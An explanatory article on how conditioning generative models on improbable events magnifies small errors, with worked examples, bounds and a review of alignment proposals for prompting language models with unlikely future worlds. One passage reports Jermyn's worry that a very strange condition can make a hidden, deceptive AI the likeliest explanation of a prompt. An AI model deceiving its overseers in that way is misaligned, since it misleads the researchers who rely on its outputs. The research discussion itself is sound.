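# Why conditioning on unlikely events amplifies small errors in a model's distribution

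## Generative models, prompts and unlikely conditions

A generative model is a statistical model that learns from examples how probable each possible example is, and can then produce new ones. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, are generative models of text. People use them by conditioning, which means fixing part of a text, usually its beginning, and having the model supply the rest according to the probabilities given that part. Conditioning is an exact operation and would introduce no error in a perfect model, but trained models are only approximately right. When the condition is improbable, an error too small to notice in the model as a whole can dominate the output.

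This is a general fact about probability, but it has drawn attention mainly in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. In 2022, several alignment researchers proposed getting scientific results by conditioning language models on very unlikely situations.

### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and also for the text ending there. Multiplying these numbers along a text gives a probability for the whole:

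$$Q(w_1 \cdots w_T) = Q(w_1)\,Q(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots Q(w_T \mid w_1 \cdots w_{T-1})\,Q(\text{end} \mid w_1 \cdots w_T).$$

A program that only predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every finite text. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that "language model" originally meant a probability distribution over texts. They note one pathological exception, in which some of the probability goes to texts that never end, and cite a proof that this does not happen in common models.

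Suppose a town's weather office publishes a two-word bulletin every day, and only four different bulletins ever occur.

| Bulletin | True distribution P | Learned distribution Q |
|---|---|---|
| dry, warm | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| dry, cold | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| snow, light | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| snow, heavy | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The true distribution, P, is the probability of each outcome under the process that produced the training data. Here that process is the weather office, which announces heavy snow on one day in a thousand. The learned distribution, Q, is the probability that the trained model assigns to each of the same outcomes. This model assigns "snow" a probability of 0.01 as the first word and "heavy" a probability of 0.2 after "snow", so the pair has a probability of 0.002.

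Training brings Q close to P. At each token of the training text the procedure computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average. Over data from P, the average loss is lowest when Q equals P. Even then it does not reach zero, because the weather is partly unpredictable. A perfect model of the bulletins would lose 0.7230 nats per bulletin (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). The model in the table loses 0.7234. The difference, about 0.0004 nats, is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

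$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of the model's distribution Q from the true distribution P measures the extra log loss from predicting with Q when outcomes follow P. It is also called excess loss, written κ, because a perfect model would avoid it. Developers cannot compute it directly, because they have a finite corpus and no access to P. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) states that training minimises the divergence from the corpus, and that the model approaches the distribution behind the corpus only in an idealised limit of representative data and full convergence.

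Training reduces relative entropy, but total variation distance is a more direct measure of error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, where an event can be any set of outcomes, such as "the bulletin mentions snow". In the table it is 0.001, which is the difference for heavy snow. Users are more likely to care about this measure because it tells them how wrong the model's probability for an event could be.

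Both compare the model with a source of texts, and texts are a skewed record of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. A model that does this may match P perfectly, in which case Q contains no error in the sense defined above, but users are mistaken if they read the probability of a sentence as the probability of a fact.

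The definitions fit a model most cleanly after this first stage of training, before developers train it further as a chat assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the first stage as producing a model that can simulate many characters, and the later training of current systems as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. This later training makes it less clear which distribution a user is sampling from. In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Demski complains that when he asks ChatGPT for news articles from 2030, he cannot tell whether he is getting statistical extrapolation, the conventions of science fiction or text tuned to sound helpful.

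### The prompt as a condition

A condition, E, is an event that is required to hold. A prompt is the condition that the text begins in a certain way. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts with that beginning, which *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines as the prefix probability. In the true distribution of the bulletins, the prompt "snow" has probability P(E) = 0.01.

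The conditional distribution is what remains after one removes everything inconsistent with the condition and rescales the rest to sum to one:

$$P(x \mid E) = \frac{P(x)}{P(E)} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ consistent with } E.$$

After "snow", the dry bulletins drop out, and the true conditional distribution gives 0.9 to light snow and 0.1 to heavy.

A language model can condition on a prompt without explicit division. It continues from the prompt one token at a time, and the product formula guarantees that the continuations have the right conditional probabilities under Q. It is easy to overlook how improbable a prompt was, because continuing from a one-in-a-trillion opening takes no more computation than continuing from a common one of the same length, and the output doesn't indicate that the opening was unlikely.

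Many conditions cannot be expressed as a prompt. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning*, describes a prompt as a very restricted kind of condition that fixes particular tokens in advance. No opening words are equivalent to the condition that a text never involves violence. One could sample texts and discard those that fail, but this takes 1/Q(E) attempts on average, which is impractical for rare conditions. Jermyn instead proposes fine-tuning, or further training, with a reward for the desired property and a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. At the optimum, each text's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and then rescaled, which is a softened form of conditioning. When a reader objected that a good prompt can come close to many of these conditions, Jermyn conceded that a valid chess game was a poor example but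 maintained that prompts cannot capture some conditions.

### Possible worlds

A model that predicts text well has to reflect the causes of that text somehow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares a language model to a predictor of what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole chain from events in the world, to what people write on the internet, to the text that a developer collects for training. Given a prompt, such a predictor would have to infer which hidden states of the world were likely to have produced it, and then continue the text accordingly.

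Suppose the bulletin reads "snow, heavy". Heavy snow may be on its way, or a clerk may have typed the wrong word. Under P, the joint probability of this bulletin and the first explanation is 0.0008, and for the second explanation it is 0.0002. The alignment literature calls such explanations "possible worlds", meaning ways the text could have come about, each with a weight. Before conditioning, the weights of all worlds add up to one. Conditioning multiplies each world's weight by the probability that this world would produce the observed text, which reduces most weights to zero or nearly zero. The remaining weights add up to P(E), here 0.001. Conditioning then divides them by P(E), which multiplies them by 1,000 and gives 80% for snow and 20% for the clerk's error. A rarer text has a smaller P(E), so this factor is larger.

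Conditioning on an event changes the probabilities of earlier events as readily as later ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, news that someone will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. These inferences depend heavily on what else the model has learned. In another of their examples, a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If the training data contained little about him, a return to his family would be a natural explanation, but if the data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation would become much less likely and an earthquake would become a serious candidate.

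Real language models may not contain anything like these worlds. Hubinger and colleagues treat the camera picture as a hypothesis and list rivals to it, including that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics. One reader of Jermyn's work on conditioning doubted that a capable model would simulate anything, pointing out that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. The arithmetic applies either way, since any distribution over texts has conditional distributions. The picture of worlds is useful because it suggests which continuations will gain the probability that the condition removes from others.

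### What a prompt can require

A user can prompt the model with a bulletin announcing heavy snow, but no prompt can rule out every world in which it didn't snow, as the clerk's slip illustrates. Hubinger and colleagues use the term observation conditional for a condition on what someone sees or writes, rather than on what is true. Their example comes from earlier work on finding out what a predictive model "knows". A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a thief can take the diamond and leave a screen showing its picture in front of the lens. Conditioning on the camera's image therefore leaves open whether the diamond is still there.

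Hubinger and colleagues ran into the same limit in a small trial with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. When the prompt was only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model's continuation began with a statement that, regrettably, no single solution exists. This was a sensible prediction, since a document with that title would probably not contain a full solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the model produced text that claimed to give a full solution. They could not tell whether this text was the model's best attempt at a solution or merely the kind of document that claims to have one. The trial does little more than illustrate the difficulty, because it used one sample per prompt and a model that had already gone through further training.

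Conditioning on more observations narrows the possibilities. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on independent reviews of a document, on news coverage from reliable outlets, or on date and web address labels that developers would attach to all training text. Demski also wants to train models on labelled text, so that a user can condition on a label such as "publication date: 2030" instead of describing the year in prose. Such labels make it harder for fiction to pass as fact, but they are still observations, and somebody can forge or misplace them. No training text would carry the label 2030, so the model might still draw on science fiction, as Demski admits.

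### Why anyone wants unlikely conditions

Users have reason to impose an improbable condition when they want something that nobody has yet written, rather than a routine document such as a weather bulletin or a business letter. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) consider using a very capable model to advance alignment research. They imagine prompting it with invented press statements, news articles and publications from a world that had made alignment a priority, followed by the title of a survey of that world's research. If the invented world is much like ours, the survey will contain roughly what our own researchers would have written anyway, so the user has to ask for an unlikely world to get much better results.

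Asking for a document from the distant future may not avoid this problem. A solution that would be astonishing today could be quite probable by 2050, but a model trained only on past text may treat the request as a present-day document with a false date. Hubinger and colleagues thought the models they had in 2023 were more likely to do this than to treat the document as really from the future. They asked one model to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, and it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic (the same article could fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100), and they drew only a weak conclusion from it. If they are right, a model asked for a solution from 2050 in effect conditions on the solution existing now, which is far less probable.

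The boldest proposal of this kind is the "Patient Research" prompt that Jermyn (2022) set out in *Conditioning Generative Models*. He wanted the work of a civilisation that had taken its time over AI. His prompt begins with a list of observations:

- In the year 2000 humanity agrees to ban research into more capable machine learning. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, and software that performs optimisation comes under strict oversight.
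- Humanity also agrees to spend 2% of GDP on solving the alignment problem.
- These arrangements hold for two thousand years. Some people violate the ban, but none of them builds a system with human-level abilities in any domain on a given benchmark.
- In the year 4000 researchers claim to have solved the problem. They produce a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs that its methods work.
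- Over the following century others check the textbook, both by machine and by independent reading, and confirm it.

The prompt then ends with an announcement of the textbook's contents, and the model has to supply them.

Jermyn calls this world improbable and says that nobody knows how to specify a probable world in any detail. The problem extends well beyond his example, because each added requirement multiplies the probability of the whole by a number below one. If ten requirements each had one chance in ten, given those before them, P(E) would be one in ten billion. The details that make the prompt attractive, such as the long peace and the independent checks, also make it so unlikely.

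The post's argument therefore depends on an assumption in its opening lines, that the model is a good generative model of the world and remains one whatever we condition it on. Jermyn wrote at the end that without this robustness to conditioning, most of the exciting uses become much less plausible. As a safeguard, he proposed sampling several textbooks from slightly different scenarios, comparing them, and running their proofs through proof checkers built in our own world. The proof checkers would catch a false proof however bad the distribution was. Comparing the textbooks is weaker protection, because they all come from the same learned distribution and may share its errors.

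In a July 2022 follow-up, Jermyn dropped the assumption and asked what was still possible. He now supposed that a model can extend its training data into the future but cannot reliably model altered pasts. If a prompt described a history without an industrial revolution, for instance, the model might still include aeroplanes because they are so common in the training data. Every condition must then concern the time after the data end, which rules out a ban in the year 2000. Jermyn instead proposed much more modest requests: the next five years of posts on an alignment research forum, the same five years with somewhat more effort on chosen problems, or a note from 2027 on what researchers wished they had worked on. To gain time, one could add a fairly believable event, such as a US ban on exporting designs for machine-learning chips. These conditions are far more probable, but they also yield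 far less research, and Jermyn expected them to fail if alignment needs a long chain of work in which each step depends on the one before. He was cautious partly because a very strange condition can make a hidden, deceptive AI the most likely explanation of the prompt.

The other part does not require a deceptive AI. In *Training goals for large language models*, Treutlein (2022) observed that conditioning on something very unlikely leaves a set of possible worlds with little total weight, so slight inaccuracies in the model's distribution might have a large effect. He did not derive this or estimate the size of the effect. In the weather bulletins, Q is wrong by one part in a thousand overall, and by one part in ten once the first word is "snow". How wrong can a nearly correct distribution become after conditioning on an unlikely event?

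## How dividing by a small probability enlarges an error

Imagine 1,000,000 equally probable worlds. Ten satisfy a condition E; nine of those are good and one is bad. A model has learned this distribution correctly, except that it represents five of the nine good worlds as bad.

| Kind of world | True count | Model's count |
|---|---|---|
| Condition holds, good | 9 | 4 |
| Condition holds, bad | 1 | 6 |
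| Condition does not hold | 999,990 | 999,990 |

The model is wrong about five worlds in a million, so its total variation distance from the truth is 0.000005. Conditioning on E discards the last row. Of the ten worlds that remain, one is bad under the true distribution and six are bad under the model's, so the model's conditional probability of a bad world is 60% instead of 10%.

The same five worlds are wrong before and after conditioning, but they go from five in a million to five in ten because conditioning divides every remaining probability by P(E) = 0.00001. The error becomes 100,000 times larger, and this multiple is called the amplification factor.

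### The bound on total variation distance

No model can do worse than this for the same overall error and the same P(E). Write $P_E$ and $Q_E$ for the conditional distributions and $d_{TV}$ for total variation distance. If P and Q are at a distance ε, and both give E a positive probability, then

$$d_{TV}(P_E, Q_E) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{P(E)}.$$

To prove this, suppose first that Q(E) is no larger than P(E), and take any event A inside E. Its conditional probabilities are P(A)/P(E) and Q(A)/Q(E). Replacing Q(E) with the larger number P(E) can only make the second fraction smaller, so

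$$\frac{P(A)}{P(E)} - \frac{Q(A)}{Q(E)} \;\le\; \frac{P(A) - Q(A)}{P(E)} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{P(E)}.$$

The last step holds because ε is the largest difference between P and Q on any event, so the model can underestimate the probability of A by at most ε. If the model instead overestimates the probability of A given E, it underestimates that of the rest of E by the same amount, and the argument applies to the rest of E. If Q(E) is larger than P(E), swapping P and Q throughout gives the bound ε/Q(E), which is smaller than ε/P(E).

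The divisor is always the larger of P(E) and Q(E), so ε/Q(E) is also a valid bound. This helps a little in practice because a user can compute Q(E) for a prompt but not P(E). The overall error ε is still unknown.

In the million worlds, ε/P(E) is 0.000005/0.00001 = 0.5, which is exactly the shift from 10% to 60%. The weather bulletins also reach the bound, with 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The bound therefore cannot be tightened without further assumptions, although several published versions are looser. *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for the GHZ Game* (2020) uses 2ε/P(E), and *Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013) uses 3ε/(2P(E)). The 2013 proof adds a term for the error in the probability of E to a term for the error in what happens inside E, but the two errors cannot both be at their maximum at once.

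The factor of one follows from a more general result in Wang and Gorodetsky's *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (2025). They study Bayesian inference, where a noisy observation makes some possibilities more credible without necessarily excluding any. Their factor is the observation's largest probability (or probability density) under any possibility, divided by its average over all possibilities, called the evidence. A prompt is a special case because every text either agrees with it or does not. The largest value is then 1 and the average is P(E), so the factor is 1/P(E). Wang and Gorodetsky's result halves the factor in an earlier result from *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019).

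Imposing a condition in stages can enlarge an error as much as imposing it all at once. If E consists of two requirements, the first multiplies the error bound by one over its probability, and the second by one over its probability given the first. The product is again 1/P(E). Wang and Gorodetsky use this reasoning for methods that process data in batches and make a new approximation after each batch. How much an error made at one step can grow depends only on how improbable the later data are.

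Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information once P(E) is at or below ε. A better proof would not help, because the conditional error can reach 1. For example, a model with an overall error of 0.00001 could replace all ten worlds that satisfy the condition with worlds of a kind that never occurs under P, and its conditional distribution would then have nothing in common with the true one.

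Whether a condition is too unlikely therefore depends on the quality of the model. *Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* requires the event's probability to be "large relative to the original approximation error". In one of its examples, many objects are rearranged at random, and the numbers of short cycles behave almost like independent random counts. The probability that no object stays in its place is about 0.37, so conditioning on this event increases the error bound only about fourfold, even with the looser constant. For very unlikely conditions, the paper recommends changing the approximation itself, which a user cannot do by prompting a fixed model.

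### The bound in terms of training loss

Training reduces the excess loss κ rather than total variation distance. A bound in terms of κ comes from splitting it into parts.

For any outcome x inside E, P(x) is P(E) times the conditional probability $P_E(x)$, and the same holds for Q. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \ln\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)} + \ln\frac{P_E(x)}{Q_E(x)}.$$

The same split works outside E. Write $\bar E$ for the event that the condition fails. Averaging over all outcomes under P then gives the chain rule for relative entropy:

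$$\kappa = \left[P(E)\ln\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)} + P(\bar E)\ln\frac{P(\bar E)}{Q(\bar E)}\right] + P(E)\,D(P_E\|Q_E) + P(\bar E)\,D(P_{\bar E}\|Q_{\bar E}).$$

The bracket is the excess loss on the question of whether the condition holds. The other two terms are the excess loss on everything else, inside and outside E, each weighted by how often that case occurs. Relative entropy is never negative, so the middle term cannot exceed the total, and

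$$D(P_E\|Q_E) \le \frac{\kappa}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose that a text from one of the million worlds reveals only which row of the table the world belongs to. The model gives the condition its correct probability and makes no error outside it, so both the bracket and the last term are zero. The excess loss is

$$\kappa = 0.000009\,\ln\tfrac{9}{4} + 0.000001\,\ln\tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.0000055 \text{ nats},$$

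and the conditional value is 100,000 times larger, at about 0.55 nats. The example attains this bound too.

Pinsker's inequality converts the result back into probabilities, since it bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the relative entropy. For 0.55 nats, the conditional error is at most 0.52, close to the actual 0.5. Conditioning must come first, because applying the inequality to κ gives an overall error of at most 0.0017, and dividing that by P(E) gives 166, which is useless as a bound on a probability. When only the training loss is known, the relative entropy bound therefore preserves far more information, though it becomes uninformative about probabilities when P(E) falls to about half of κ.

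The log loss on a prompt also gives the amplification factor. A perfect model's total log loss on the prompt is ln(1/P(E)), which *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for the GHZ Game* notes is also the relative entropy of $P_E$ from P. For the million worlds, this loss is 11.5 nats. Each additional nat multiplies both bounds by e (about 2.7), and at 23 nats the factor is ten billion.

These bounds are weak for real language models. κ is the excess loss over a whole text, so it adds up across tokens. A model with an excess loss of just 0.01 nats per token would have a κ of 10 nats on texts of a thousand tokens. The bound would then guarantee nothing useful about a conditional distribution over whole texts, however probable the condition. Since language models do answer many prompts sensibly, something other than this guarantee must explain why.

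### Why the average loss hides the fault

A developer could try to find the five faulty worlds by comparing the model with a perfect one on fresh texts. Both models assign the same probability to any text where the condition fails, so their losses on that text are equal. There is a 99% chance that the condition holds in none of 1,000 fresh texts, which would make the measured losses identical. With 100,000 texts, that chance is still 37%.

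When the condition holds, the faulty model usually does worse than the perfect model. Its loss is 0.81 nats higher on a good world but 1.79 nats lower on a bad world, because it assigns bad worlds too high a probability. A single text in which the condition holds can therefore make the faulty model look better. Averaged over all texts, the faulty model's loss is higher by κ, or 0.0000055 nats, which would be too small to show up in a reported loss of, say, 2.31 nats per text.

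The log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities measures the evidence for one against the other. Each text from P adds κ nats of evidence on average, so it takes about 1/κ, or 180,000, texts to collect one nat, which changes the odds by a factor of e. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The standard result uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the number of samples the best test needs to err less than one time in ten is roughly one over this quantity. In the example that is about 320,000. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) makes explicit that the result holds only up to multiplicative constants, so the two figures agree as well as one could expect.

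Suppose we take five texts from worlds that satisfy the condition and call the model faulty if at least two are bad. This rule would wrongly flag a perfect model 8% of the time and miss the faulty one 9% of the time. But collecting five such texts takes 500,000 draws from P on average, and nearly all of them are discarded because they don't satisfy the condition. Prompting the model doesn't help, because it supplies unlimited draws from $Q_E$ but none from $P_E$.

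The same difficulty remains with better methods for measuring the model. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when that probability is too small for ordinary sampling to detect. Such an estimate would show how often the model produces a bad world, but finding the correct frequency would still require other evidence.

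A corpus of many millions of texts would contain enough examples to expose this particular fault. Rarer conditions require far more texts, because a fault that adds 0.55 nats to the average loss inside E adds only 0.55 × P(E) to the overall loss. If P(E) is one in ten billion, as in the earlier example of ten requirements, it takes about 18 billion texts to collect one nat of evidence. This shortage affects training as well as testing, because rare texts contribute little to the average loss that training minimises.

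### Conditions of probability zero

As P(E) shrinks, the permitted error grows relative to ε. When P(E) = 0, the definition of conditional probability fails because it divides zero by zero. A conditional probability can sometimes still be defined as a limit, by conditioning on slightly wider events of positive probability and narrowing them, but the answer can depend on how they are narrowed, which is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

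Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the Earth's surface, and someone learns which meridian (a line from pole to pole) it is on. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) derives two answers for the probability that the object is within 30° of the equator. If one narrows a strip of constant width around the meridian, the object is equally likely to be anywhere along the line, so the probability is 60/180, or one third. If one instead narrows a range of longitudes around the meridian, the region is widest at the equator and tapers to nothing at the poles, so more of its area is near the equator and the probability is one half. Both regions shrink to the same line, and the distribution over the globe is the same in both cases.

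In the other example, two independent quantities X₁ and X₂ each follow the standard bell curve, and the condition is that they are equal. One can state this condition as a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. Conditioning on the difference makes 0 the most probable value of X₁, while conditioning on the ratio makes the density at 0 zero. For a ratio to be within 1% of 1, small numbers must be much closer together than large ones, so narrowing the ratio around 1 favours values away from zero.

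When the conditioning event has probability zero, two people can agree on the probability of every event and still disagree about the conditional distribution. Bungert and Wacker (2020) argue in *The lion in the attic* that, without a further rule, almost any probability distribution can serve as the conditional one on such an event.

Mathematicians have responded by asking for more information about the condition. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero is inadmissible, while Borel wanted the measurement described realistically enough to reveal events of positive probability. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) explains that the ambiguity disappears if the condition is that a specified random quantity took a certain value. Bungert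 and Wacker propose a canonical choice based on geometry. Trésor and Lukashchuk instead have the statistician declare how to measure distance as part of the model, before looking at any data.

Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated an instrument that fixes one angle of a rotating body almost exactly, along with a noisy sensor for the body's full orientation. They then inferred a second angle, running 2,000 trials at each noise level. When the analysis used the instrument's geometry, the 90% intervals contained the true angle 90% of the time. When it used the wrong geometry, coverage departed from 90%, and the gap grew as the sensor became noisier. Neither of the two geometries was right for both instruments they tried.

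Language models work with discrete tokens, so the paradox does not arise for them in this form. A related problem arises when the process behind the training data would never produce a certain prompt, such as the label "publication date: 2030" on a text collected years earlier. The true conditional distribution is then undefined, but the model will usually still give the prompt some small probability and continue from it. Giving this prompt a probability of one in a billion raises the training loss by about a billionth of a nat, whichever continuations the model makes likely. The training distribution therefore does not determine how the model continues the prompt. That depends on how the model generalises, and one has to judge the output by some standard other than P.

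### What the bounds permit

When P(E) is positive, the bounds limit how large the conditional error can be, but the actual error can be smaller, even zero. Cvetković and Lie (2025) give a simple example in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*. Let P be uniform between −2 and 1, and Q uniform between −1 and 2. Their total variation distance is one third, but conditioning both on the interval from −1 to 1 gives the same uniform distribution, because they differ only outside it. The bound allows an error of up to one half in this case.

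Cvetković and Lie also prove lower bounds, and conclude from them that sensitivity to errors generally increases as the observation becomes less probable. This conclusion does not carry over to prompts, because the bounds assume that every possibility gives the observation a probability above some fixed positive number, and any text that begins differently from the prompt gives it a probability of zero. Even where the assumption holds, the lower bound does not force the error to grow if P and Q give the observation the same probability. In that case, the bound is the original error multiplied by the smallest probability that any possibility gives to the observation, divided by the average. That ratio is at most 1, so the theorem guarantees that some error remains but not that it grows.

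*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) reports that two statisticians who observe the same data may reach opposite conclusions, even if their models are arbitrarily close in total variation distance. The difference between the models that causes this has to be tailored to the data. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) defends this by noting that worst cases in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depend on the data. That defense is fair if the aim is to find out what can be guaranteed. It is less convincing as a forecast for a language model, because training fixes the model's errors before a user chooses the prompt, and nobody selects the errors to do the most damage on that prompt.

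Suppose the five errors had fallen on worlds picked at random from the million, turning good ones bad and bad ones good. The chance that any of them landed among the ten worlds satisfying the condition would be about 1 in 20,000. If none did, the conditional distribution would be exactly right, even though the overall error would still be 0.000005. A real model's errors are unlikely to be scattered like this, because an unlikely condition selects rare cases, where training has the least data to correct errors. How much those errors grow depends on what kind they are.

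## Which errors grow and which do not

Suppose the weather model gave snow a total probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, but kept light snow nine times as probable as heavy snow. Its overall error would be 0.009, nine times that of the model in the earlier table. But after the prompt "snow", its probabilities for light and heavy snow would be exactly right.

To see why, compare the two conditional distributions. For any outcome x inside E,

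$$\frac{Q_E(x)}{P_E(x)} = \frac{Q(x)/P(x)}{Q(E)/P(E)}.$$

The numerator is the factor by which the model over- or underestimates the probability of x. The denominator is the average of that factor over E, weighted by P. In the example, the model gives every snow bulletin a tenth of its true probability, so the numerator and denominator are both 1/10 and the error cancels. An error confined to outcomes outside E does not affect the formula. The conditional distribution is wrong only to the extent that the factor varies across outcomes in E, and how much it varies depends on the kind of error.

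### Proportional errors

If the factor Q(x)/P(x) stays between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ everywhere in E, its average does too. Dividing one by the other gives

$$e^{-2\eta} \le \frac{Q_E(x)}{P_E(x)} \le e^{2\eta}.$$

This bound does not depend on P(E). If the model gets every probability in E right to within about 10% (η = 0.1), the conditional probabilities are right to within about 22%. The largest possible total variation distance is tanh(η/2), which here is about five percentage points, whether the condition has one chance in ten or one in a trillion.

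Statisticians call a set of distributions with limits of this kind a density ratio class. According to *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025), updating on data or summing probabilities over irrelevant details turns one such class into another. The paper credits Larry Wasserman with showing in 1992 that no other kind of class has both properties. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) gives a short proof that a Bayesian update that leaves every possibility some weight does not change the logarithm of the ratio between the factor's largest and smallest values. By this measure, such an update neither worsens nor repairs the error. A prompt excludes most texts, so the largest and smallest values come from fewer texts, and the number can fall but not rise.

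A proportional error can still be amplified enormously. In the million worlds of the previous section, suppose the model makes five of the ten worlds in E 10% too probable and is otherwise right. The overall error is about 0.0000005. After conditioning, the five worlds together have a probability of 52.4% instead of 50%. The error has grown almost 48,000 times, but it is only 2.4 percentage points because the limit on Q/P kept the original error small enough.

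The difficulty is that the limit has to hold for every outcome in E, including outcomes that never occurred in the training data.

### Contamination

A model might be right except that, with a small probability ε, it draws from some other distribution C:

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon C.$$

C is called a contaminant. To find its influence after conditioning, treat "the outcome came from C" as a hypothesis. Its joint probability with E is εC(E), and the joint probability of E with the correct part of the model is (1 − ε)P(E). The contaminant's share of the conditional distribution is therefore

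$$\frac{\varepsilon\, C(E)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,P(E) + \varepsilon\, C(E)}.$$

Take a contaminant with a weight of one in a million that always produces E.

| P(E) | Contaminant's share after conditioning |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 50% |
| 0.00000001 | 99% |

The share reaches one half when P(E) is about equal to ε. A hundredfold rarer condition leaves almost nothing of the correct model.

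Conditioning on an unlikely event E increases the contaminant's share only if E is more probable under C than under P, because conditioning multiplies the odds ε/(1 − ε) by C(E)/P(E). If E is equally rare under both, the share stays at ε, and if E is rarer under C, the share falls. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an extreme case in which a small component gains share. It mixes 1% of a good image model with 99% of a bad one, such as white noise. Samples from the mixture are bad 99% of the time. But if a user supplies part of a real image and asks for the missing pixels, the good model gives the visible part so much more probability than the bad one does that its share rises to nearly one, and the mixture does about as well as the good model alone.

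Developers of older language models added contamination on purpose. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, by counting which words followed them in the training text. Most counts are zero, and a single unseen combination in a test text would make the loss infinite, so developers "smooth" the model by giving every word some probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) considers a model that looks at four preceding words and has been smoothed with the uniform distribution, which makes all words equally likely. Once the model samples a word that its counts would have ruled out, the recent words form a sequence it never saw in training. It has no counts for that sequence, so the next word comes from the smoothing distribution alone. The smoothed model generates nonsense, even though the same model writes locally coherent text without smoothing.

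The contamination model comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber used it in the 1960s to describe data with a small proportion of gross errors. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, applied it to a Bayesian's prior, the distribution over hypotheses before seeing any data. They let C range over a class of distributions and examined the resulting range of posterior probabilities. If C can be any distribution, the range has an exact formula, which *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* quotes from earlier work. For a prompt, if s is the share of a contaminant that always produces E, as in the table, then an event whose true conditional probability is p can have any probability from (1 − s)p to (1 − s)p + s. For example, if p = 10% and s = 50%, the range is from 5% to 55%.

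Berger and Berliner also studied narrower classes, such as symmetric contaminants with a single peak. This kind of restriction limits how much probability C can concentrate on one far-off observation. Whether it is reasonable depends on what we know about the source of the error. For a language model, there is little reason to expect the contaminant to have such a shape.

Contamination can add probability to an event, but it removes at most a fraction ε of the event's original probability, since Q never falls below (1 − ε)P. This makes it milder than an arbitrary error of the same total variation distance. When P(E) = ε, an arbitrary error can replace everything in E, while contamination can account for only about half of the conditional distribution. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) presents the contamination, total variation and density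 ratio classes as common models in robust statistics. These classes behave very differently when conditioned on rare events, even if they look equally tight beforehand.

### Errors in the tail

A model's distribution may have a slightly wrong shape, so that its error is negligible in the middle and grows towards the extremes. Many errors, like this one, are neither a uniform rescaling nor a separate bad component.

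Suppose two instruments send readings equally often, and the readings from each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model has learned instrument A exactly but gives instrument B a standard deviation of 1.05. Since half of the readings come from B, the excess loss is

$$\kappa = \tfrac12\left(\ln 1.05 + \frac{1}{2 \times 1.05^2} - \tfrac12\right) \approx 0.0012 \text{ nats}.$$

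A reading above some threshold arrives without a label, and we ask the model which instrument sent it. The right answer is always 50%.

| Condition | P(E) | Model's probability of instrument B |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | 0.023 | 56% |
| above 4 | 0.00003 | 69% |
| above 6 | 0.000000001 | 85% |
| above 8 | 0.0000000000000006 | 95% |

For a reading of x from instrument B, the factor Q/P is $e^{0.0465x^2}/1.05$. It is 0.998 at x = 1, where readings are common, and 5.1 at x = 6. It has no upper limit, so the model will be almost certain that a sufficiently extreme reading came from B. If the model's standard deviation had instead been too low, at 0.95, it would have given only a 12% probability that a reading above 6 came from B.

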